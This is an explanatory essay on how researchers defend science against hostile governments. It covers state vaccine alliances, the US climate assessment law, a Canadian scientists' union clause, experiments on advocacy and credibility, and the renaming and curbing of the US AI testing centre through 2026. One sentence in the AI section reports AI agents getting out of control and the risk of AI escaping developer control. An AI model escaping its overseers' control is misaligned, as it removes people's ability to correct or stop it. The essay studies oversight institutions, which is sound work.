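US states could act without a court ruling because they hold most of the legal power over vaccination. Federal bodies recommend vaccines, but states decide which ones children need for school. *New Executive Order Undermines Child Health* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court upheld compulsory vaccination by states in 1905 and school vaccination requirements in 1922.

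Two groups of states published their own advice in September 2025, three months after Kennedy dismissed the old ACIP. California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington formed the West Coast Health Alliance. HealthDay (2025) reports that its first guidance recommended COVID-19 vaccines more broadly than the CDC did. Northeastern health officials talked informally for months before announcing the Northeast Public Health Collaborative. Valley News (2025) lists ten member states, from Maine to Maryland, with New Hampshire staying out. New York City also belongs, and AABB's *Northeast States Announce Public Health Collaborative* (2025) describes working groups on vaccines, laboratories, data collection and emergency planning.

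The states could move this fast partly because they relied on medical societies for the science. The West Coast Health Alliance's *Consensus WCHA 2026-2027 Respiratory Virus Season Immunization Recommendations* draws on the American Academy of Pediatrics and the national societies of obstetricians and family doctors. In January 2026 the Northeastern group backed the academy's childhood schedule, according to the New Jersey Department of Health's *Northeast Public Health Collaborative Recommends American Academy of Pediatrics Vaccine Schedule* (2026). The states add legal authority, which medical societies lack. California, for instance, adopts the academy's schedule under state law. The California Department of Public Health's *CDPH Issues Immunization Recommendations for 2026-27 Respiratory Virus Season* (2026) says that state-regulated insurance still covers every vaccine the department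 recommends.

The alliances are only part of the movement. KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026) counted 27 states and the District of Columbia that had rejected at least some of the new federal advice on childhood vaccines by January 20, including every state with a Democratic governor and four with Republican ones. News From The States put the count at 29 states and the District by March 10. It also reported that Virginia left the federal schedule in February, just after a Democrat took over as governor. A future governor could return the state to that schedule, so these policies depend heavily on elections.

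Opponents of vaccination can also use state governments. Georgetown's centre cites a New York Times analysis of more than 200 proposals in 34 states to reduce access to vaccines or weaken public trust in them. Nine became law, and no state dropped its core vaccine requirements. Supporters of the bills plan to try again next session.

The president has since put pressure on the states directly. On August 10, 2026, he signed an executive order calling for changes to childhood vaccination, including separate shots for measles, mumps and rubella. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that these aren't currently available in the United States. The order also directs the attorney general to challenge state laws that conflict with parents' authority, and federal departments to make sure that states receiving their money allow religious exemptions. Only California, Connecticut, Maine and New York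 refuse such exemptions for school entry. Each belongs to one of the alliances, so the states doing most to resist federal policy also risk losing federal grants.

A coalition of states is suing over the cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a federal judge in California let the case go ahead because the states plausibly claimed that the cuts could raise their health costs and force them to adjust their laws. Congress could block states from acting in other fields, though the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws.

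### A climate report required by law

Congress can also protect research in advance by making the government publish it. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the National Climate Assessment, a report on climate change for the president and Congress, at least every four years. The report must cover subjects such as farming, water and health, and project major trends 25 to 100 years ahead.

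The main volume of the fourth assessment came out in November 2018 under President Trump, who rejected much of its content. More than 300 experts had worked on it, and they projected that by the end of the century warming could cost some parts of the US economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The White House released it on the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news, but the findings were intact. Trump said of the economic findings, "I don't believe it."

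The law gave officials a good reason not to suppress the report, but it would not have stopped them from softening it. The drafting process probably did more to prevent softening. The government had published a draft for comment a year earlier, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had reviewed it, so any journalist could have compared the final report with the draft and found what was missing.

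In April 2025, before there was a draft of the next assessment, the administration cancelled the funding and dismissed nearly 400 volunteer authors by email, saying it was re-evaluating the assessment's scope. That summer the website holding the earlier editions went offline. NASA said it would host them, then said the law required the government only to present the reports to Congress.

NASA may have been right on a narrow reading of the 1990 law, which sets a deadline, a list of subjects and two recipients. The law doesn't specify who must write the assessment, guarantee them a budget or require old editions to stay online. The authors were volunteers, so they had no jobs to defend before an appeals board. The fifth assessment came out in November 2023, so the sixth isn't due until November 2027, and nobody can sue over a missed deadline before then.

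In the last such lawsuit, environmental groups sued in 2006 after George W. Bush's administration missed a deadline in late 2004. A federal judge ruled for them in August 2007, and the government published an assessment in May 2008, about three and a half years late. The same delay after November 2027 would push the next assessment to 2031, more than two years into another presidency. The administration could also meet the deadline with a short report by a few authors it picked, and a court would be much more reluctant to rule that a report is bad than that it is late.

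A better law could deal with these gaps by having an independent body choose the authors, giving them money that agencies can't redirect, and requiring the government to publish the drafts and keep every edition available. A president could still fight such a law, but would have to break it openly.

### Canada's scientists and their union

Stephen Harper's Conservative government, which took office in Canada in 2006, tightened control over what its scientists told the press. From November 2007, communications staff at Environment Canada had to coordinate every interview. Several other departments copied the policy. Scientists who had once taken reporters' calls directly now waited for approval, sometimes for days, and media officers often sat in on the interviews. Kristi Miller, a fisheries scientist, could not publicly discuss a salmon paper she had published in *Science*.

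*The Big Chill* (2013) reports a survey by the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the largest union for the country's government scientists. In June 2013 the union invited 15,398 members to take part, and 4,069 did. Of these, 90% said they couldn't speak freely to the media about their work. Over the previous five years, 37% said they had been stopped from answering a question they had the expertise to answer. Another question found that 24% had often or sometimes been asked, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions in a government document.

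The last figure, 24%, includes requests from businesses, campaigners and other agencies. For managers and political staff alone it was 19%. However, a quarter of respondents said the question didn't apply to them, and excluding them raises the 24% to 32%. The union quoted a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but this doesn't allow for the likelihood that frustrated scientists were keener to reply. Still, even if every member who ignored the invitation had felt free to speak, the respondents who didn't feel free would make up nearly a quarter of everyone invited.

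The survey created a record that hadn't existed. One scientist told the union that managers gave an instruction about delayed climate data "off the record", because the public could have requested a copy of an email. One person couldn't have proved a pattern from conversations like that, and would have been easy to identify if they had tried. A union could ask thousands of people and publish only the totals.

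The government did not relax its rules in response. In a statement quoted by Global News, it stressed its support for research and its wish to get more ideas from the laboratory to the market. The rules lasted until the Liberals, who had promised to let scientists speak, won the election of October 2015. The scientists' union had campaigned openly against Harper's government, which it didn't normally do. That may have helped, but it also gave Conservatives a reason to regard the union as an opponent.

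New ministers told scientists within weeks that they could talk to the press. The next minister could withdraw that promise, so the union bargained for a clause in its members' contracts. Under agreements reached from December 2016, government scientists may speak publicly about science and their own research without being official spokespeople, provided they respect the public service's code of ethics. If a manager refuses to let them speak, they can file a grievance. The clause gives them no general right to criticise policy.

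When the union repeated its survey in 2017, 53% of the scientists still said they couldn't speak freely to the media, a large fall of 37 points. Much of that fall might have happened without the contracts, because the new government had lifted the old rules more than a year before. The number who still felt constrained is more worrying. Some managers had probably kept their old habits, and some scientists may not have known about the new right.

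The Liberals have governed Canada ever since, so no hostile government has tested the clause. The EPA cancelled most of its union contracts, which suggests that a contract offers little protection if labour law lets the government cancel it.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Time to a result | Main costs | What could undo it | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suing over a constitutional right (South Africa) | Ten and a half months from filing to final judgment | Lawyers, sworn evidence and years of enforcement | Slow compliance | A right that courts will enforce, and a movement to follow up |
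| Suing over procedure (US vaccines) | Eight months from filing to a temporary order | Lawyers, staff time and access to the department | An appeal, or the same decision with better procedure | A procedural law, and a plaintiff who can show harm |
| State governments (US vaccines) | Three months from ACIP's dismissal to the first guidance | State staff, and federal grants put at risk | Elections, or federal restrictions | State legal powers, and scientific advice from outside government |
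| A legal duty to publish (US climate) | Three and a half years after the missed deadline | Little until someone has to sue | Repeal, lack of money or a token report | A law with a date and required contents, and public drafts |
| A union contract (Canada) | Nine years from the media rules to the clause | Long campaigning, and some political neutrality | Renegotiation or a change in labour law | A large membership, a record of the problem and a willing employer |

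State officials acted fastest because they needed nobody's permission and already agreed with the researchers. Because this route depends on that agreement, it offers little to people in states whose governments side with the president. Courts are slower, but they can bind officials who disagree and can move quickly once someone asks for an emergency order. The medical groups requested one on January 26, 2026, and Murphy ruled seven weeks later.

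The South African judgment has the firmest basis, because a government would have to change the constitution to escape it. A procedural ruling may last only until the government follows the correct procedure, but a delay of a year or two can still be useful if it includes an event that could change the policy, such as an election.

Researchers can prepare for most of these routes long before they need them. They can publish drafts and methods so that others can see any later changes, and join a society or union that could act for them. Laws take longer and usually need support from both parties. Congress passed the 1990 climate law under a Republican president, when climate divided the parties much less than it does now. Scientists who want a similar duty to publish in a newer field would do well to ask for it before a hostile government takes office.

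## Speaking in public without losing credibility

Several of the allies described above depend on voters, so researchers have a reason to address the public directly. But many fear that people will stop believing their findings if they do. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 58% of scientists said they were willing to engage in advocacy, but only 29% said they did.

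### Whether advocacy spends trust or defends it

In 2024 Ulf Büntgen, an environmental scientist at Cambridge University, argued for keeping climate science separate from climate activism. People who share his view think the public listens to scientists because they seem to have no stake in the outcome. A scientist who campaigns gives up that advantage, and her colleagues may lose some of it, whether or not they agree with her.

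Critics of this position reply that nobody engages with climate change from a morally neutral standpoint. One response, excerpted in The Living Library's *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism*, adds that Büntgen never clearly defined activism. *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism* (Anguelovski et al., 2025) argues that scientists have a responsibility to take part because their expertise puts them in a good position to change policy. If they stay silent, people who know less will make the argument instead.

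Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists. Some feared being accused of bias and of abusing their authority, while others thought that warning the public was a duty and a way to defend science's credibility. Both groups worried about independence.

Researchers can test whether speaking out reduces trust, but this dispute is also about what scientists' authority covers. Good Authority, a political science website, points out that certainty about the science doesn't make the right response certain, since policy also depends on attitudes to risk, liberty and justice. For example, a toxicologist may know what dose of a chemical is harmful without knowing how much a town should pay to avoid it.

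"Advocacy" can also mean very different acts. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) describes the climate scientist Simon Donner's continuum, which ranks statements by how much value judgement they contain. Four points along it matter most here, and an invented case of polluted wells shows how they differ.

| Act | Example | What the listener has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a finding | "Nitrate in these wells has doubled in ten years." | The measurements |
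| Warning of a risk | "Babies who drink this water could fall ill." | The measurements and a prediction |
| Backing a policy | "The state should limit fertiliser." | That the benefit also justifies the cost to farmers |
| Backing a candidate | "Vote for Smith, who will limit it." | Everything else Smith stands for |

### What people say they want

Most people trust scientists, and more want them involved in policy than don't. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that most people in most countries trusted scientists. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 54% supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it.

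Americans are more divided. Thürmer and colleagues also cite a 2024 Pew Research Center poll in which 51% of Americans said scientists should take an active role in policy debates. That view was held by 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in October 2025, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. That gap has hardly changed since 2021, though Republicans' confidence is still far lower than in early 2020.

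If opinions held steady between the two polls, at least 30% of Republicans have confidence in scientists but don't favour an active policy role for them. When a Republican government is hostile to a line of research, these are probably the people a scientist most needs to reach, and they may accept her findings but resent her recommendations.

Polls about what scientists should do are a poor guide to how people react when a scientist does it. To measure those reactions, researchers have to show people actual statements.

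### Findings and warnings

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one Facebook post by him, according to a co-author's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. The six versions of the post ranged from a plain finding to support for a specific policy. All but the one favouring nuclear power left the credibility of Wilson and his colleagues unharmed, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*.

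With about 200 readers per post, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.28 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller loss of credibility. Kotcher's team was also cautious about the result, and Donner warned in a commentary, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), that scientists should not take it as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

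Warnings can reduce a scientist's credibility on some subjects. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, cite an earlier experiment in which simply describing the risks of a politically divisive issue affected how credible people found the scientist, depending on their party. This happened with marijuana but not with climate change. A scientist can't assume that a warning will sound neutral just because it includes no recommendation.

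Safety researchers can probably admit uncertainty without losing trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust. In 23 of the studies, sources who stated their uncertainty were trusted about as much as those who did not. A researcher who leaves out error bars to sound more convincing is therefore being less honest, probably without gaining any trust.

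### Backing a policy

How backing a policy affects a scientist's credibility depends partly on the policy. Beall and colleagues tested newspaper opinion pieces by a climate scientist. She seemed more credible when she suggested education campaigns than when she only gave information, but the benefit disappeared when she recommended regulation. The result for regulation is the relevant one here, because most safety research eventually leads to regulation.

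Van Sebille and colleagues gave 996 Dutch readers one of two texts by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. One text was neutral. In the other, the professor urged readers to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers of the second text rated him more credible, by about 0.18 standard deviations as estimated from the reported significance test, but felt no more inclined to change their gardens. Readers less concerned about climate change tended to find him less credible when he advocated, while concerned readers found him more credible. Few people object to garden plants, so a more contentious subject might divide readers more.

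Recent experiments on protest, a more confrontational way of backing a policy, have produced conflicting results. Dablander and colleagues showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, while in others a fictional environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest. The scientist's role made no difference to trust in environmental scientists generally. The data were about 38 times more likely if the role had no effect on trust than if it had one. Republicans did not react worse to the scientist's involvement than Democrats did. But the scientist's involvement did not increase opposition to drilling or donations to climate groups.

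Thürmer and colleagues did find that people judged an activist scientist slightly less competent. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures and spoke to the media. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They agreed with both scientists about equally.

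The second experiment, with 636 Americans, compared an activist arrested for trying to block a freight railway with a scientist who taught and did research.

| What readers rated | Arrested activist | Non-activist | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the scientist's findings (0 to 10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
| Trust in others in the same field (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |
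| Readers' own intention to act (0 to 10) | 6.31 | 6.99 | 0.23 |

The losses were smaller among left-leaning readers, and among those furthest to the left the activist did not significantly reduce trust in the field.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Dablander and colleagues asked about the individual scientist only in the versions where that scientist endorsed or joined the protest, so they had no uninvolved scientist for comparison. Thürmer and colleagues included one, but they may have exaggerated the loss of credibility. Their non-activist "openly answers questions" and "provides evidence-based information", which would make anyone sound trustworthy. Every reader also rated both scientists, which made the contrast obvious.

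That doesn't explain why only one team found damage to the wider field, but readers' attention might. When Dablander and colleagues asked readers to describe the article, only 29% of those who had read about a scientist mentioned a scientist. In the other experiment, readers saw a whole profile of the activist. Perhaps a protesting scientist harms her colleagues only when people notice that she is a scientist, and she is usually invited because she is one.

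Evidence from a real protest gives some support to the more pessimistic result. *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists* (Motta, 2018) compared opinions before and after rallies held across the United States in April 2017. Liberals became more positive about scientists and conservatives more negative, although attitudes to scientific research did not polarise. Motta surveyed only 350 people, two days before the march and two days after, as he explains in Scientific American. The short interval makes another event less likely to have caused the change, but he couldn't tell whether the change lasted.

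*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on all these forms of advocacy. It found no consistent evidence that advocacy helps or harms credibility, and any effects were modest, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*.

There is less evidence on the kinds of dissent government scientists have used most. Dablander and colleagues list a 2024 study of collective advocacy among those that found no loss of credibility, but none of these experiments asked people to judge a scientist who had resigned. Resigning might affect credibility differently from protesting, because giving up a salary is evidence that a scientist means what she says.

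### Backing a candidate

Endorsing a politician does the clearest damage to credibility. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* backed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told a random selection of roughly 4,260 participants about the endorsement and compared their answers with everyone else's.

Trump supporters who learned that *Nature* had endorsed Biden rated its editors about 0.9 points less well informed and 0.6 points more biased on a five-point scale, according to dhicks (2023), in *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal*. They also became much less likely to ask for *Nature*'s articles on how well vaccines worked. Their trust in scientists in general fell too, though by considerably less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and Zhang, who ran the study, found little sign that anyone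 had changed their mind about either candidate.

The vaccine result is the most troubling, because it shows people turning down health information they might otherwise have read. *Nature*'s editors replied that staying silent also has downsides (Bailey, 2023, *Virtue Signaling by Scientific Journals Backfires, New Study Finds*). That is true, but this statement gained them almost nothing to offset the loss.

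Newer experiments had similar results. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026) reports three experiments, with 6,281 participants in total, on the positions journals took in the 2020 and 2024 elections. Trust in science fell, mostly among moderates and conservatives. The fall among moderates matters because journals can't assume that moderates would have ignored them anyway.

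Even so, a peer reviewer of Zhang's paper pointed out that it showed a backlash could happen, not that one had happened in 2020 (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour, 2023). Zhang made sure participants knew about the endorsement, but most voters don't read *Nature*. If one Trump supporter in twenty had heard of the endorsement, the average fall of 0.9 would have been less than 0.05 across the whole group.

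### From trust to influence

A hostile government can make many more people aware of a scientist's endorsement or arrest by mentioning it, and calling her a campaigner, whenever she publishes an unwelcome result. The experiments may understate how much a public statement damages her credibility when the people in power want to discredit her, because nobody in them argued against the scientist. But they may overstate the damage because participants gave their ratings minutes after reading and might have forgotten the statement within a week.

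Most of the participants were also American. Thürmer and colleagues note that support for scientists' public engagement is strongly tied to trust in science in the United States, but that the link is weaker or reversed in some other countries. A warning that sounds partisan to Americans may not sound partisan to people elsewhere.

A bigger problem is that the experiments measured trust, which is only a means to influence. The scientists in them usually lost little credibility, but they didn't persuade many people either. If a researcher wants to change readers' minds with a single statement, the likely gain is about as small as the likely loss of credibility.

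A researcher's public statement can also give a legislator something to cite, prompt a journalist to ask for documents or persuade an official to resume negotiations. Linus Pauling's campaign against nuclear testing added to the pressure for a treaty even though officials distrusted him. Thürmer and colleagues acknowledge that disruptive protest may succeed by attracting attention even if it makes the protesters less popular. None of the experiments described here measured a statement's effect on a government's decision, so the case histories are still the better evidence on influence.

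### Who should speak and what to leave out

Organisations that supply evidence to everyone have the most to lose from taking sides. A journal, a public laboratory or a body that reviews vaccine trials should stay out of elections, because supporters of the losing candidate will need its information too. An individual scientist risks less by endorsing a candidate, but she should at least keep her employer's name off the endorsement.

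Backing a policy is more often worthwhile, and a research group can divide the work. One person can maintain the measurements and report only what they show, while a colleague argues for a limit or a ban. This protects the credibility of the data if the government attacks the recommendation. The arrangement is honest only if both admit that they work together. Other colleagues should have some say in it, since the advocate's reputation may also damage theirs.

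The advocate should also say where the evidence ends and her own judgement begins. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research in which scientists lost trust when they tried to persuade people who had expected information, but not when they were open about their motives. About the polluted wells, she might say that fertiliser limits would eventually clean the groundwater, that filters would protect babies sooner, and that in her own view both are worth paying for. Someone who disagrees with her view on spending can still use what she said about the limits and filters.

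A safety researcher speaking in public can leave out mentions of political candidates, remarks about officials' motives and opinions on subjects she hasn't studied without losing credibility, but she can't leave out results that the government dislikes. A careful tone won't protect her from officials who object to the result itself, as James Hansen found at NASA.

### Messengers from the government's own side

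Listeners also judge a warning by who gives it. If a scientist's opponents expect her to demand regulation whatever the evidence shows, they learn very little when she demands it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance she would warn if the danger were real ÷ chance she would warn if it were not).

Suppose a conservative official thinks there is a 20% chance that a chemical is dangerous. He believes an environmental campaigner would warn about it 95% of the time if it were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe, so her warning raises his estimate only to 23%. He believes a scientist who usually opposes regulation would warn 60% of the time if it were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were safe. The scientist's warning would raise his estimate from 20% to 75%, even if she cited the same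 study as the campaigner. These percentages are invented, but it is rational for the official to respond this way because he has reason to think the scientist would have kept quiet if the evidence were weak.

This probably helps explain why people listened to C. Everett Koop, a conservative opponent of abortion, on condoms and AIDS. He also had an official post and a good report, so his case can't show how much his politics contributed.

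This doesn't mean a conservative scientist can make conservatives trust science in general. A University of Amsterdam team surveyed 7,800 Americans about 35 scientific fields and tried five ways of raising conservatives' trust in scientists, but conservatives' suspicion barely changed, according to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*. A messenger from the government's side is more likely to help with a single decision, where the official knows the messenger's record and can see that the conclusion is inconvenient for her.

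For that to work, she has to reach the conclusion herself. Researchers looking for such an ally should give her the data and the strongest objections to their own findings, and accept that she may reach a different conclusion. If they write her statement and the official finds out, he will give her warning no more weight than theirs. She may also become less persuasive with repetition, because an official who hears her call for regulation several times will start to expect it.

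## What happened to the government institutes that test AI

The US government's AI testing centre has spent almost two years under an administration that wanted "safety" removed from the centre's name. The centre's leaders complied with most demands and described their work in the administration's terms, so their experience is the closest thing AI safety has to a test of accommodation and reframing as ways to keep influence.

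The centre tests frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Its evaluators assess, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at President Joe Biden's direction, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models, though no law required them to. Later that year it and its British counterpart published the results of pre-release tests on one model from each company.

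### The first renaming

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. The administration left the institute out of that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. In March, NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. NIST also told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

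The institute narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE that spring. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described a draft press release under which the institute would keep largely the same duties, including international work. But the name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), no longer included "safety."

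The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new centre, CAISI, as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes Lutnick complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that he wanted CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would also look for foreign influence in AI systems made by US adversaries.

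The word "demonstrable" may have mattered more than the absence of "safety". Governments already knew roughly how to measure whether a model helps with hacking. In 2025 they had much less evidence on whether an AI system might escape its developers' control, and a centre that studied only demonstrated risks would never collect that evidence. But by November 2026 journalists were regularly reporting on AI agents that had got out of control, so a CAISI evaluator could reasonably argue that this risk was now demonstrable.

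Some safety advocates welcomed the change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Much of what followed supports his view. NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay inside the agency and act as industry's main contact for testing. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. The United States also stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes, which has since removed "safety" from its name.

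The companies kept cooperating too. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CAISI published only some of its evaluations.

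### Collin Burns's short appointment

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He was gone within days, and accounts of his departure conflict.

The department said it selected someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction removed that. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting, says that he started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Both accounts could be true, because people often spend their first week in a job completing onboarding paperwork.

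The more important disagreement is over who made the decision. Commerce described it as its own. The Post's anonymous sources said that White House officials were worried about Burns's time at Anthropic, and that some senior figures had not known beforehand that he had been selected. Anthropic was in a legal battle with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk", yet the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using its newest model, Mythos Preview, at the time.

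Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had moved across the country and given up valuable shares in Anthropic to take the job. Ball thought the objection was plainly to Burns's association with Anthropic, and he called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". A government could still reasonably hesitate to let someone test the models of a company he has just left. If Ball is right about the objection, though, Burns could not have overcome it by describing his work differently.

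His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. The testing programme continued, and Fall announced the new company agreements within weeks. For other AI researchers, however, the episode made leaving a company for a government post look riskier, because the job might last less than a week.

### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI models. It called for a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. It also directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

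A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share results within government. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

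Security concerns explain only part of the halt. Officials feared that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed evaluation might show an attacker which model to use and what to ask. That is a reason to withhold methods and the most dangerous results, but it doesn't explain why CAISI could not say whether a model's safeguards had held up, or publish work on ordinary software flaws.

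Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked for a compromise of this kind. In his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims and asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies. He said CAISI's two published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026, had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. His office presented the request as a way to keep America's competitive edge (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

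Budd was close to an ideal advocate because he belonged to the president's party, accepted the president's goal and asked for something officials could grant without admitting a mistake. OpenAI, a company CAISI tests, had also called for a stronger centre shortly before the halt. Congress asked more questions in August, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November, five months after the start of what officials had called a pause.

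His examples of what CAISI had published include an evaluation that found faults in a Chinese model, a result that suits an administration competing with China. Publishing it shows that CAISI could report results, but it is a weak test of whether CAISI could report ones the administration disliked. An unflattering evaluation of a leading American model would have been a much better test.

The administration also kept the rules for testing secret. It finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in November Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents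 (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore could not see the results of the government's tests or check how it was supposed to run them.

### A third name and no permanent director

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department had introduced him in April simply as "the next Director". According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent head within weeks. As of November, it had not done so.

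Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes Fall as the third testing chief to leave in about a year, while MeriTalk reports two departures in three months. At either rate, few people would have had time to set a research programme or build enough standing to contest a White House order.

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. In the autumn, CAISI received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Officials applied the new term even to old web pages such as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency last changed on September 30.

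Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year.

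An informal arrangement makes responsibility hard to trace. Raman is officially the acting director, but if someone at the White House phones an evaluator and asks her to drop a finding, he may never hear about it. CAISSI's evaluators would need to confirm such calls by email, as a NASA press officer did in the Hansen affair, though classification may limit what they can show anyone.

### What complying preserved

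CAISSI has survived, and it can test models from more companies than its predecessor could. In other respects it has lost a lot.

| | AI Safety Institute, end of 2024 | CAISSI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Publication | Results of pre-release tests on American models | None since the June order |
| Stated scope | The science of AI safety | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks, and foreign AI systems |
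| Leadership | A director within NIST | An acting head, with staff informally reporting to the White House |

Accommodating the administration probably helped the centre survive 2025. Officials who regarded "safety" as a cover for regulation had less reason to close a centre that measured threats to national security. But the centre also had backers in both parties and in industry, and by 2026 its testers had skills the administration urgently wanted. It might have survived under its old name, but this can't be tested because the US had no similar institute that refused to change.

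The new wording was less help to CAISI in publishing its results. CAISI had adopted the administration's reasons for testing AI, and in June officials used one of those reasons, security, to stop it from publishing. An institute that describes its results as national security information will find it hard to argue that the public should see them. The scientists who advised Eisenhower on a test ban had the same difficulty. Still, officials might have classified the results because of the new models, whatever CAISI called itself.

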